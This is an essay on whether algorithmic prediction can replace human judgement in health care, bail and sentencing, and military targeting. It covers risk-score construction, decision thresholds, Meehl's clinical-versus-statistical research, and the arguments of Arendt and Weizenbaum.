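# Can algorithmic calculation replace human judgement in health care, courts and warfare?

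## What judging and calculating are, and how hospitals, courts and armies combine them

Doctors, judges and military commanders make decisions about individual people without knowing how things will turn out, and over the past few decades all three have begun to use computed advice. A program estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, how likely a defendant is to offend again, or whether a vehicle on a drone's camera is a military one, and somebody acts on the estimate. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Prisons have used statistical prediction since the early 1980s, according to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018). Newer systems learn their rules from large collections of past cases, and the newest can write a verdict in prose. The dispute is over what happens to human judgement when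 these systems are used, and whether calculation can replace it.

Judgement is deciding what a particular case is, or what it requires, when no rule fully settles the matter. Calculation is producing an output from inputs by numerical steps, whether a person set those steps or a machine learned them.

### A referee and a handball

A football referee both judges and calculates during a match. Under the International Football Association Board's rulebook, *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), a goalkeeper who controls the ball by hand for more than eight seconds concedes a corner kick. Counting the eight seconds is a calculation that a stopwatch would do better than the referee.

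Handball, by contrast, can require the referee to judge intention, which no instrument on the pitch measures. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2021/22* makes it an offence to touch the ball deliberately with the hand or arm, and also to touch it when the arm has made the body "unnaturally bigger", meaning that the arm's position is neither a result of the player's movement nor justified by it. When the ball strikes a sliding defender's trailing arm, the referee has to decide whether the defender meant to touch it. If the handball denied the opponents an obvious chance of a goal and the referee awards a penalty, the current Laws require a red card for a deliberate offence and only a yellow for a non-deliberate one.

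Rule-makers can reduce the need for judgement, but they have trouble eliminating it. World Soccer Talk's *IFAB changes accidental handball rules after Fulham controversy* (2021) reported IFAB's acknowledgement that the interpretation of handball had not always been consistent. IFAB's clarification still required referees to judge whether the position of the arm was "justifiable". Even the eight-second count begins only when the referee decides that the goalkeeper has control of the ball. For some offences, IFAB sets no number. A player gets a yellow card for "persistent" offences, but no specific number or pattern of offences defines "persistent".

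Much of the philosophical debate borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between determining and reflecting judgement, from his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* (2006) quotes his definition of judgement as the capacity to think of a particular thing as contained under something universal, such as a rule, principle or law. Judgement is determining when a person already has the rule and applies it to the case, and reflecting when the person has only the case and must find a universal that fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*, reflecting judgement includes sorting natural things into genera and species and judging that something is beautiful.

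The handball call is mostly determining judgement, since the referee has the Law and asks whether this arm, in this tackle, falls under it. Reflecting judgement is needed when no rule covers the case. IFAB acknowledges that its Laws cannot deal with every situation, and it expects the referee to decide the rest in the spirit of the game, often by asking what football would want. A doctor whose patient's symptoms match no known disease is in a similar position, as is a court faced with a kind of harm that no statute mentions.

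Determining judgement is only sometimes calculation done in someone's head. A person can know a rule without knowing which cases fall under it, and a second rule for applying the first would itself need applying. A conventional computer program avoids this regress because somebody turns the case into inputs before the program runs.

### How a score is made

Most of the disputed systems are classifiers, which sort cases into classes. Many compute a score first. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in England launched in 2017 to support officers' custody decisions, shows where people make choices in this process.

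The builders first choose a target variable, the measured quantity the system will predict. It is often a stand-in for what people care about. A police force would like to know who is dangerous, for example, but HART predicts whether a person will commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none in the two years after an arrest. Its data came from the force's own computer system, so unrecorded offences could not count.

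Next the builders gather past cases with known outcomes. For HART these were 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, each described by 34 features such as age, gender, earlier offences and postcode. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that nobody can observe whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have offended if released, so earlier human decisions limit which cases the system can learn from.

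The next step is to fit the model. In the simplest kind, a learning procedure searches for the weights, one for each feature, that bring the predictions as close as possible to what happened. In an invented example, everybody starts at −2.5, each earlier arrest adds 0.4, and being under 25 adds 0.8. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests scores −2.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −0.5. The logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into a probability between 0 and 1, here about 38 percent. A 40-year-old with no arrests scores −2.5, which gives about 8 percent. If the weights are rounded to whole numbers, they form a points table that a clerk or a nurse can add up by hand.

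The weights reflect correlations, not causes, and a correlation can disappear when the population changes. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that worked on emails from 1995 but may fail on those from 2017. Builders therefore test a model on cases that were not used to fit it (for HART, 14,882 custody events from 2013). Even a good result holds only for future cases that arise in the same way as the test cases.

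The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which somebody acts or the system advises action. A lower threshold misses fewer true cases but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. HART handles this trade-off differently. It consists of 509 decision trees, each a branching series of if-then questions, and its forecast is the most common result among them. Before anyone built the model, senior members of the force helped decide that missing a future serious offender was a worse mistake than overestimating the danger from a harmless one. The finished tool makes roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one.

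A points table has a handful of weights, and anyone can see what each does. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers reaching it, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. It may have millions of weights or far more, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a doctor or lawyer would recognise. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next fragment of a text, then train further on examples and ratings of good answers. They have usually not fitted it to data on a particular outcome, such as rearrest or sepsis. Given a case file and a question, it computes probabilities for the possible next fragments, selects one and repeats. The resulting text can give a verdict with reasons, though the model may not have computed a score for the case or applied a threshold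 that anyone set.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs k, and the patient has the disease with probability p. Treating is a mistake if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Holding back is a mistake if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × k. Treating is the better bet when pk is greater than 1 − p, which is to say when

p > 1/(1 + k).

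*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version. The benefit, B, is how much better off a diseased patient is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment, and k is B divided by H.

If failing to treat someone who needs it is nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't (k = 9), the threshold for treatment is a 10 percent risk. If it is four times as bad (k = 4), the threshold is 20 percent. In a group of a hundred patients who each have a 12 percent risk, treating everyone would give an average of 88 people a treatment they did not need, for a total harm of 88 if each unnecessary treatment counts as 1. Treating no one would leave an average of 12 people without a treatment they needed, for a total harm of 108 with k = 9 or 48 with k = 4. A doctor who uses k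 = 9 would therefore treat these patients and a doctor who uses k = 4 would not, even though both accept the 12 percent estimate and calculate correctly.

The example's figures of 10 and 20 percent are plausible. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) considers whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample, from a man whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer is using a risk threshold of 10 percent, and so treats missing such a cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold can vary with the patient. A man with young children may want the biopsy at a lower risk, and one who dislikes invasive procedures may want it only at a higher one, but the guide describes a threshold above 20 percent as unreasonable.

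A score can't be used to make a decision without a threshold. Vickers and colleagues point out that a model that puts a patient's risk at 40 percent is no help in choosing if nobody knows whether that is high or low. The number of false alarms that is acceptable to avoid one miss has to come from outside the model, and *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls it "a clinical judgment".

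The formula needs accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking of patients. If every prediction were divided by ten, the ranking would stay the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk would be told it was 4 percent and go home without a biopsy. The formula also assumes that the only choice is between treating and not treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of a further test, which gives two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease falls between them.

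A subtler problem arises when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The classic formula counts that event twice, once as a probability and once as a harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues replace it with the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the share of events that the treatment prevents. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes an equally bad side effect in 1 percent of patients, it is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If it prevents a fifth of them, the threshold drops to 5 percent. Somebody still has to judge how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack, and the threshold doubles for a patient who minds the side effect twice as much.

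### Who formally decides

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. It may warn that two drugs interact, estimate the risk of sepsis, or mark the spot on a scan where a tumour might be. The clinician formally decides and can normally dismiss the advice.

Bail and sentencing scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or offend again, based largely on age and criminal record. American examples include the Public Safety Assessment, for release before trial, and COMPAS, which Wisconsin has used in sentencing. The judge receives the score with the rest of the file and then decides.

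Targeting systems search camera feeds, intercepted communications and other records to find, classify or rank objects and people that a force might attack. When a system suggests a target, a commander or operator formally approves the strike. Some defensive weapons are built to stop incoming missiles that leave no time for approval, so they can fire without it once a person has switched them into that mode. That person authorises firing in an area for a period of time, and no one decides on each target.

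### Two meanings of replacement, three kinds of transparency

We cannot infer from formal authority how much a person still decides, and "replacement" can mean two things. Replacement in practice means that no person decides the individual case. Replacement in kind means that the system does the same thing a person does in judging. A speed camera linked to automatic fines replaces a police officer in practice, though nobody supposes that it judges. By contrast, someone could hold that a language model drafting a court's opinion does just what a judge does, even though a judge still checks and signs every page. A hospital can therefore take doctors out of a decision without showing that its software judges, and it could do so even if software were proven unable to judge.

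In practice, calculation can also replace human judgement to different degrees. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish a classifier's output from the consequential decision that a person usually makes after consulting it. If the person accepts every output without reading it, they decide very little themselves.

Calls for "transparency" conflate three demands. Transparency of choices means disclosing the purpose, target variable, data and threshold that people chose. Transparency of mechanism means disclosing how the system gets from inputs to output, and transparency of performance means disclosing how often it errs and for whom. A system can have one without the others. Anyone can follow a points table printed on a card without knowing why its makers chose rearrest as the outcome to predict or how often the table is wrong. A neural network may have a thorough public record of its errors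 even though nobody can trace how it reached a given answer.

There are four positions in this dispute. The first is that a formula should decide wherever it predicts better than people do. The second is that people must make some decisions themselves, however well a formula predicts. The third is that calculation cannot replace judgement at all, because human judgements give every calculation its purpose and meaning. On this view, what varies is how openly people disclose those judgements and how much users reflect on them. The fourth is that algorithms can be inspected more fully than the people whose decisions they inform or take over.

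## The case for letting a formula decide where it predicts better

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the classic case for this position in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He had come to psychology through Freud and then studied under strict behaviourists, and he wanted to know which questions about people should be left to clinicians and which to statisticians. He concluded that for one large class of questions, statistics would never do worse than clinicians.

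*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the limits of that class. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, and the clinician and the formula must have the same information. This can include interviews, life history and test results, as long as somebody can put it into machine-readable form, and clinicians may still have to do much of that observing and recording. Meehl compared how clinicians and statistical rules carry out the last step, combining the information into a prediction. Clinicians do this informally, in their heads, while a statistical rule uses a fixed procedure based on how often each outcome followed in past cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

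In the 1940s, even this limited claim was not widely accepted. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he will either reoffend or not, and the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave a good reply in 1952. If every patient is unique, clinicians have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they too rely on what they have seen happen to other patients, sometimes only two or three.

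### A century of comparisons

The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board, listed 21 factors such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

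Burgess also compared his tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was likely to violate parole were right 30 percent of the time for one psychiatrist and 51 percent for both the other psychiatrist and the tally. Predictions that a man was unlikely to violate it were right 85 and 80 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 86 percent for the tally. The tally was not very accurate, but it did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could label hard cases "uncertain".

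*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known meta-analysis, pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour to compare the accuracy of clinicians with that of formal procedures for combining data. The formal procedures were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. The formal procedures had the advantage regardless of the task, the type of clinician or their experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that meeting the person gives them an edge.

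Meehl's own summary was slightly more favourable to formulas. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies. A later meta-analysis, Aegisdottir (2006), had similar results to the first. Recht reports that 52 percent of its 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 10 percent favoured clinicians, and 38 percent were about even.

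Formulas predict better than experts in a third to a half of the studies, roughly as well in about half, and seldom worse, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. For advocates of formulas, matching the experts is nearly as good as beating them, because a formula is cheap to run and always gives the same answer for the same data. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further than most, arguing that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and that some should hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the result.

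These contests compared clinicians of the twentieth century and the early 2000s with the tables and equations of the time. Recht's 2025 paper offers a new explanation of the old result but no new contest. Formulas can now use a wider range of information. Recht notes that language models can process detailed electronic health records, whereas in 1986 Meehl was still remarking on how badly machines recognised printed characters.

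### Why formulas win

According to Kuncel (2013), human judgement falls short at the step that Meehl singled out, because people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. One reason is that they combine it differently each time. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name.

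The cost of noise follows from a simple identity. Suppose that somebody makes many estimates, each of them off by some amount. The average of these errors is the bias. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. Write each error as b + d, where b is the bias and d is the deviation from it. The square of the error is b² + 2bd + d², and the middle term averages out to zero because the deviations do. That leaves

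mean squared error = bias² + noise².

A person whose errors alternate between −1 and +7 has a bias of 3 and a noise of 4. The mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, and its square root, a measure of the typical error, is 5. A formula that is always off by 4 has a larger bias but no noise, so its typical error is 4, which makes it more accurate than the person.

Under the same identity, a group of people can do better than the formula. If four people with a bias of 3 and a noise of 4 err independently, averaging their estimates halves the noise to 2. The typical error falls to √(9 + 4), or about 3.6, which is lower than the formula's. But few courts or hospitals can put four people on every decision. The formula also makes the same mistake every time, which is serious if the mistake falls mainly on one group of people.

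A formula does not always need carefully chosen weights. Burgess gave every factor the same weight, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended such crude formulas in a 1979 paper. They work better than one might expect because changing the weights often has little effect on how people rank. If two unrelated factors are on the same scale and one matters twice as much as the other, a score that weights them equally still has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Precise weights can even make predictions worse, since weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting whether defendants will miss their court date. It selects a few features, fits the weights by regression and then rounds them, giving up precision to improve the predictions.

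Recht argues that statistical rules predict better than people almost by definition. When several people have identical data and nothing else is known about them, the best yes-or-no prediction for all of them is whatever happened most often in past cases with the same data. If 70 of every 100 patients with a certain record recover, predicting recovery for all 100 is right 70 times. A clinician who predicts recovery for 70 of them and relapse for 30 will be right about 58 times (49 of the 70 and 9 of the 30) if the record holds no clue about who will relapse.

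This argument assumes that the future will resemble the past and that everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. Recht calls the result "metrical determinism", meaning that the rules of evaluation determine which procedure is best. That makes the findings of seventy years of studies less surprising, but the studies still have value, because a real formula built from limited data could have predicted worse than people, and some did. However, more studies of average success will not persuade somebody who objects to evaluating doctors by averages.

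### Judges and bail

Bail is a much higher-stakes test than a psychologist's questionnaire. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines bail because judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial millions of times a year, and each time they have to predict what the defendant would do if released. The study trained an algorithm on records of past decisions and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined whom to jail.

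In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent while the share of defendants in jail stayed the same. The share in jail could instead fall by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

As with HART, the records show outcomes only for people who were released. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, and it can make an algorithm look better than it is. In an invented example, 200 defendants have identical records, but half of them make threats in the courtroom. The judge jails those 100 and releases the others, 10 percent of whom go on to offend. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will put the risk at 10 percent for everyone with that record, so releasing the jailed defendants would appear to add little crime. If 40 percent of them would have offended, the algorithm is badly wrong about them, but the mistake can't be seen in the data because there are no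 outcomes for people who were jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in several ways, one of which relies on courts having assigned cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. In the simulation, the algorithm can jail the ten defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. Because the lenient judge actually released all 90, the researchers know what the remaining 80 went on to do and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's group committed fewer crimes, the algorithm chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

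This comparison can test which additional people to jail, but it can't show what a defendant whom every judge would have jailed would have done if released. Both headline results involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend partly on estimates of outcomes that nobody saw. They are also the upper end of what a simulation found, and the gains might be smaller in a court that adopted the algorithm.

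A judge may also have aims other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity. An algorithm could then reduce total crime but do worse than the judge on those aims. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and reported that an algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities, though what makes a court score fair is disputed.

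### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the most famous counterexample to formulas. In his example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so a prediction from an actuarial table would put his chance of going this Friday at 90 percent even if he had a broken leg. Anybody who had seen the leg would put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, but replied that once a clinician makes a definite prediction from them, we can check how often predictions of that sort come true. If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding a yes-or-no formula improves accuracy only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Suppose a friend of the professor overrides the table on ten Fridays. On three of them the professor is laid up at home. On the other seven he merely looked tired at lunch, and he goes to the cinema 90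 percent of the time, as usual. On average, the friend will be right about 3.7 times out of ten, and the table would have been right 6.3 times. The friend's overrides make the predictions worse even though he knew something important that the table did not include.

A judge who often overrules a score to release people may be willing to accept more risk, so the overrides alone don't show how well the judge predicts. A fair comparison of the judge with the score has to hold the release rate fixed.

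*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether experts know things that an algorithm can't learn from its data. The paper applies the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, converts nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

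The test looks at patients who are alike as far as the algorithm can tell. If doctors are more likely to admit the patients in such a group who later turn out to need it, they must be using something that the algorithm is missing. The obvious way to form the groups is to put together patients with the same nine inputs, but this split a sample of 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues therefore used a looser definition. A group S is indistinguishable to a class of algorithms if, for every algorithm f in the class,

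|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where X is the patient's data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, then, no algorithm in the class makes predictions that follow the outcome to any useful degree. For decision trees at most three questions deep, the procedure produced seven groups.

The doctors' decisions were still correlated with the outcomes within these groups, so the doctors were picking up something that no such tree could extract from the data. Alur and colleagues also proved that using the doctor's prediction, Ŷ, within a group reduces the mean squared error in predicting the outcome, Y, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus an allowance of 2α, compared with any algorithm in the class. In practice, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the average error only from 0.144 to 0.136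 on 724 patients set aside for testing, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

The study also compared the doctors with simple rules that admit every patient whose score is above a threshold. In the study, a serious case is a patient who needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
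|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The threshold of 7 gets a much larger share of decisions right than the doctors do, but it would send home 27 percent of the serious cases. The threshold of 0 catches as many serious cases as the doctors do and sends home slightly fewer of the patients who could safely leave. Much of the doctors' apparent inaccuracy comes from treating a missed bleed as far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, which corresponds to a high value of k in the threshold formula. Any comparison that counts the two mistakes equally will make cautious experts look worse at predicting than they are.

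Alur and colleagues then looked for ways to divide the decisions between doctors and an algorithm. One policy leaves the decision to doctors in only one of the seven groups, where their judgement adds the most, and automates the other 86 percent of decisions. It admits 97.4 percent of the serious cases and cuts the share of other patients admitted from 77.0 to 53.6 percent. The researchers warn against it because guidelines recommend admitting at least 99 percent of serious cases. A more cautious policy automates decisions only for the riskiest 7.6 percent of patients and admits all of them, as the doctors were already doing.

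A more complex model, or one trained on fuller records, might capture what the doctors noticed, just as Meehl's table could have a column for broken legs. But somebody has to notice the first broken leg before anyone can add that column, and Recht lists the erosion of expertise among the drawbacks of algorithmic advice. A hospital that automates the routine cases would still rely on its doctors to recognise the exceptions, but they would have less practice in telling the two apart.

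### What a better prediction leaves undecided

Even with a perfectly accurate probability, somebody has to choose the threshold for acting on it and judge whether acting would help. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient is at high risk of suicide still has to judge whether admission to hospital would reduce that risk. Recht quotes a complaint by Wang and colleagues (2024) that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does nothing to help us discover better interventions. For example, a court that only predicts who is likely to miss a hearing may never consider whether a reminder or a bus fare would get them there.

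Defenders of formulas can accept all of this and still argue that a bad prediction makes the decision worse. Mullainathan points to evidence that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Swapping the two groups would reduce crime without changing the number of people in jail. A court concerned mainly with liberty would disagree with one concerned mainly with safety about how many people to jail, but both should prefer to jail the more dangerous ones. The defenders can therefore show that the judges' forecasts do damage without settling how much liberty is worth.

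The reply is strongest for decisions like bail, where the judge's main task is to forecast what the defendant will do. It is weaker for sentencing, where the court must also consider what the defendant deserves for a past crime. It also rests on the assumption that only the number of people jailed and the number of crimes that follow matter. A judge might think it wrong to jail someone because of their age or postcode, however well these predict crime. For that judge, a more accurate ranking of defendants would not be enough to justify the exchange.

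## The case for keeping some decisions away from calculation

Some critics would object to using formulas in certain decisions even if every prediction were correct. Their argument in its modern form dates from the Vietnam War, when American officials assigned percentages to the war's risks and even its purposes.

### Arendt on the planners of the Vietnam War

In *Lying in Politics*, published in The New York Review of Books in November 1971, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that a group of American officials she called the problem-solvers "did not judge, they calculated". They had come into government from universities and think tanks, some of them equipped with game theory and systems analysis, and they wanted formulas that would make political events as predictable as physical ones. Much of the essay is about deception. Arendt was writing about the Pentagon Papers, a secret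 47-volume history of American decisions on Vietnam that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had commissioned and *The New York Times* had published in part earlier that year.

In a 1965 memo, the Pentagon official John McNaughton assigned percentages to America's aims in the Vietnam War. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to giving its people a better and freer life. Arendt found the list refreshingly honest, but it is hard to see what evidence could have shown that the first figure should be 60.

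Arendt argued against formulas because human affairs are contingent, meaning they could always have gone otherwise. A physicist studies things that nobody made and has to wait for the facts to confirm or refute a theory. Political facts exist because people acted, and people are free to act differently, so no law makes the outcome necessary. Officials with power and a favourite theory are also tempted to make the facts fit it. She saw the same fault in memos that offered three options, two extreme and one moderate, because officials who chose among the three stopped looking for the many other possibilities.

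The planners had relevant information. In 1961 the intelligence services estimated that 80 to 90 percent of about 17,000 Viet Cong fighters were local recruits, and they found little evidence that the fighters relied on outside supplies. The United States later bombed North Vietnam anyway, partly on the theory that a revolution fails when it loses outside support.

Arendt considered an action that officials thought would probably not lead to a general war. She argued that even if the odds against war were eighty to twenty, it would not follow that the government could go ahead, because the risk was both enormous and incalculable.

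A calculation can take account of an enormous risk. If an action has an 80 percent chance of a gain G and a 20 percent chance of a loss L, its expected value is 0.8G − 0.2L, which is negative once the loss is more than four times the gain. A general war would surely be that bad, so a competent analyst would have rejected the bet as firmly as Arendt did. The deeper problem is a risk that can't be calculated. A bail score can put a defendant's risk at 20 percent because about 20 in every 100 similar defendants went on to offend. Officials had no comparable set of escalations in Southeast Asia to count, so any percentage they gave was an opinion written as a number. Arendt's argument is therefore strong against formulas for rare political choices but much weaker against scores for events that happen thousands of times a year.

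In her essay in The New York Review of Books, Arendt does not treat the problem-solvers' methods as the root of the disaster in Vietnam. An older generation of cold warriors had reasoned by historical parallel, treating every concession as a second Munich, and she thought this ruined their judgement just as much. She also noted that the decision to bomb North Vietnam went against the advice of McNamara's own systems analysts. The war is therefore poor evidence that people who calculate make worse decisions than people who don't.

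Hannah Arendt remarked that the Pentagon Papers sometimes gave the impression that a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia. Officials had written them, which suggests that people can stop judging without any help from machines. Militaries now use computers to suggest individual targets. A common demand is that a person should stay in charge, but people were in charge of every decision that Arendt criticised.

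### What computers could do and what they ought to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, directed a similar criticism at his own profession. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation, and was disturbed by how much people read into it. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. The book also includes a story from the Vietnam War, retold in the University of St Andrews' lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

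Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to ours in some areas of human life, because a computer learns from a different experience of the world than a person does. Readers often took him to be saying that computers could never be very intelligent. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach.

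His moral claim was that people should not program computers to do certain tasks, even if they could do so successfully. His main example in the response is psychotherapy. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He wrote that a surgeon has to keep some psychological distance while cutting into a patient, but should never lose sight of the whole person or lead the patient to do so. He also did not think a treatment was justified just because it "cures" people, since prefrontal lobotomy, a brain operation doctors once used for mental disorders, could be defended the same way.

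In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) condensed the book into a short argument. Its premises are that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore any experience that no language can describe. It concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. In this version, the moral conclusion depends on the claim that computers cannot fully understand human problems, so the argument would fail if a computer could.

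The objection to machine therapy does not need that claim. Treatment by a machine might make patients think of themselves as objects however well the machine understands them. The objection then depends on a prediction about patients, which Weizenbaum offered as a fear, without evidence from patients.

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was among the book's harshest critics. In a draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, and that the book's attack on mechanistic thinking, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered the claim about capacity by pointing to people who can neither see nor hear and who still develop a view of the world surprisingly like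 everyone else's. Their example shows that people can reach a similar understanding through very different senses, but it is weak evidence about a machine, which lacks the human body and human family that deaf-blind people have.

McCarthy's reply on the moral question was better. He asked whether it would be immoral to try to build a program for psychiatric treatment if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects. He had no such program himself and thought the work premature. If machine therapy left patients feeling like objects, a trial could record that as a side effect, and if it didn't, Weizenbaum's objection would lose much of its force. But Weizenbaum also feared that machine therapy would slowly change how a whole culture thought about people, and a trial of a few hundred patients could not show whether that was happening.

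McCarthy also objected to blaming rationality for bad results. When the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, we should criticise the assumptions. That fits the bombing of North Vietnam fairly well, since the government's own intelligence contradicted the theory about outside support. But his argument leaves open who will notice that an assumption is wrong. A calculation proceeds from its premises whether or not they are true, and in Vietnam the officials who had reason to doubt the premises kept using them.

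Buchanan questioned where Weizenbaum's principle would stop. Sometimes we want institutions to treat people as anonymous units, as when they count votes. Weizenbaum urged people to listen to the inner voice that tells them an act is wrong, but Buchanan replied that we don't necessarily feel safer knowing that someone else has listened to their own. The principle needs a test to distinguish cases like therapy from cases like vote counting, and later critics have proposed several.

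### Caring whether the answer is true

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which computers do, from judgement, which he argues requires commitment to the world. A nurse who sees a low sepsis score for a patient who is grey and confused will distrust the score, because the nurse wants to know how the patient is. The program that produced the score has no stake in whether the patient is well.

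This is a plausible account of why a score is not a judgement, and so of why calculation does not replace judgement with something of the same kind, but it does less to show who should decide. Doctors rely on thermometers, which have no commitment to the patient, because they have reason to think them accurate. A hospital might hand a routine decision to a formula because it cares about its patients and the formula makes fewer mistakes. People can also lack the commitment Smith asks for. Arendt's planners had reports on what was happening in Vietnam and were able to ignore them.

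The distinction matters most in situations that a system's builders did not foresee. The system will usually still return a number, and someone has to care enough about the patient to doubt it. This is a reason to keep a person involved, with the time and authority to stop the decision, but it is a weaker reason to have that person make every decision from scratch.

### A decision on one's own case

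Reuben Binns, who writes on law and computing, has examined the argument from individual justice, which holds that a decision must rest on a person's own case, not on a class of similar cases. A defendant in Wisconsin made a related complaint in *State v. Loomis* (2016), after a court used the COMPAS score in sentencing him. According to *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), by the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, he objected partly because the score drew on statistics about other people's reoffending. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge and held that the score simply gave the judge "more complete information".

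The complaint has some merit. Suppose that 95 of the 100 people in a football stand climbed the fence without paying. A court that picked one of the hundred at random and convicted him would have a 95 percent chance of being right. Most of us would still call the conviction unjust, because none of the evidence is about what he did.

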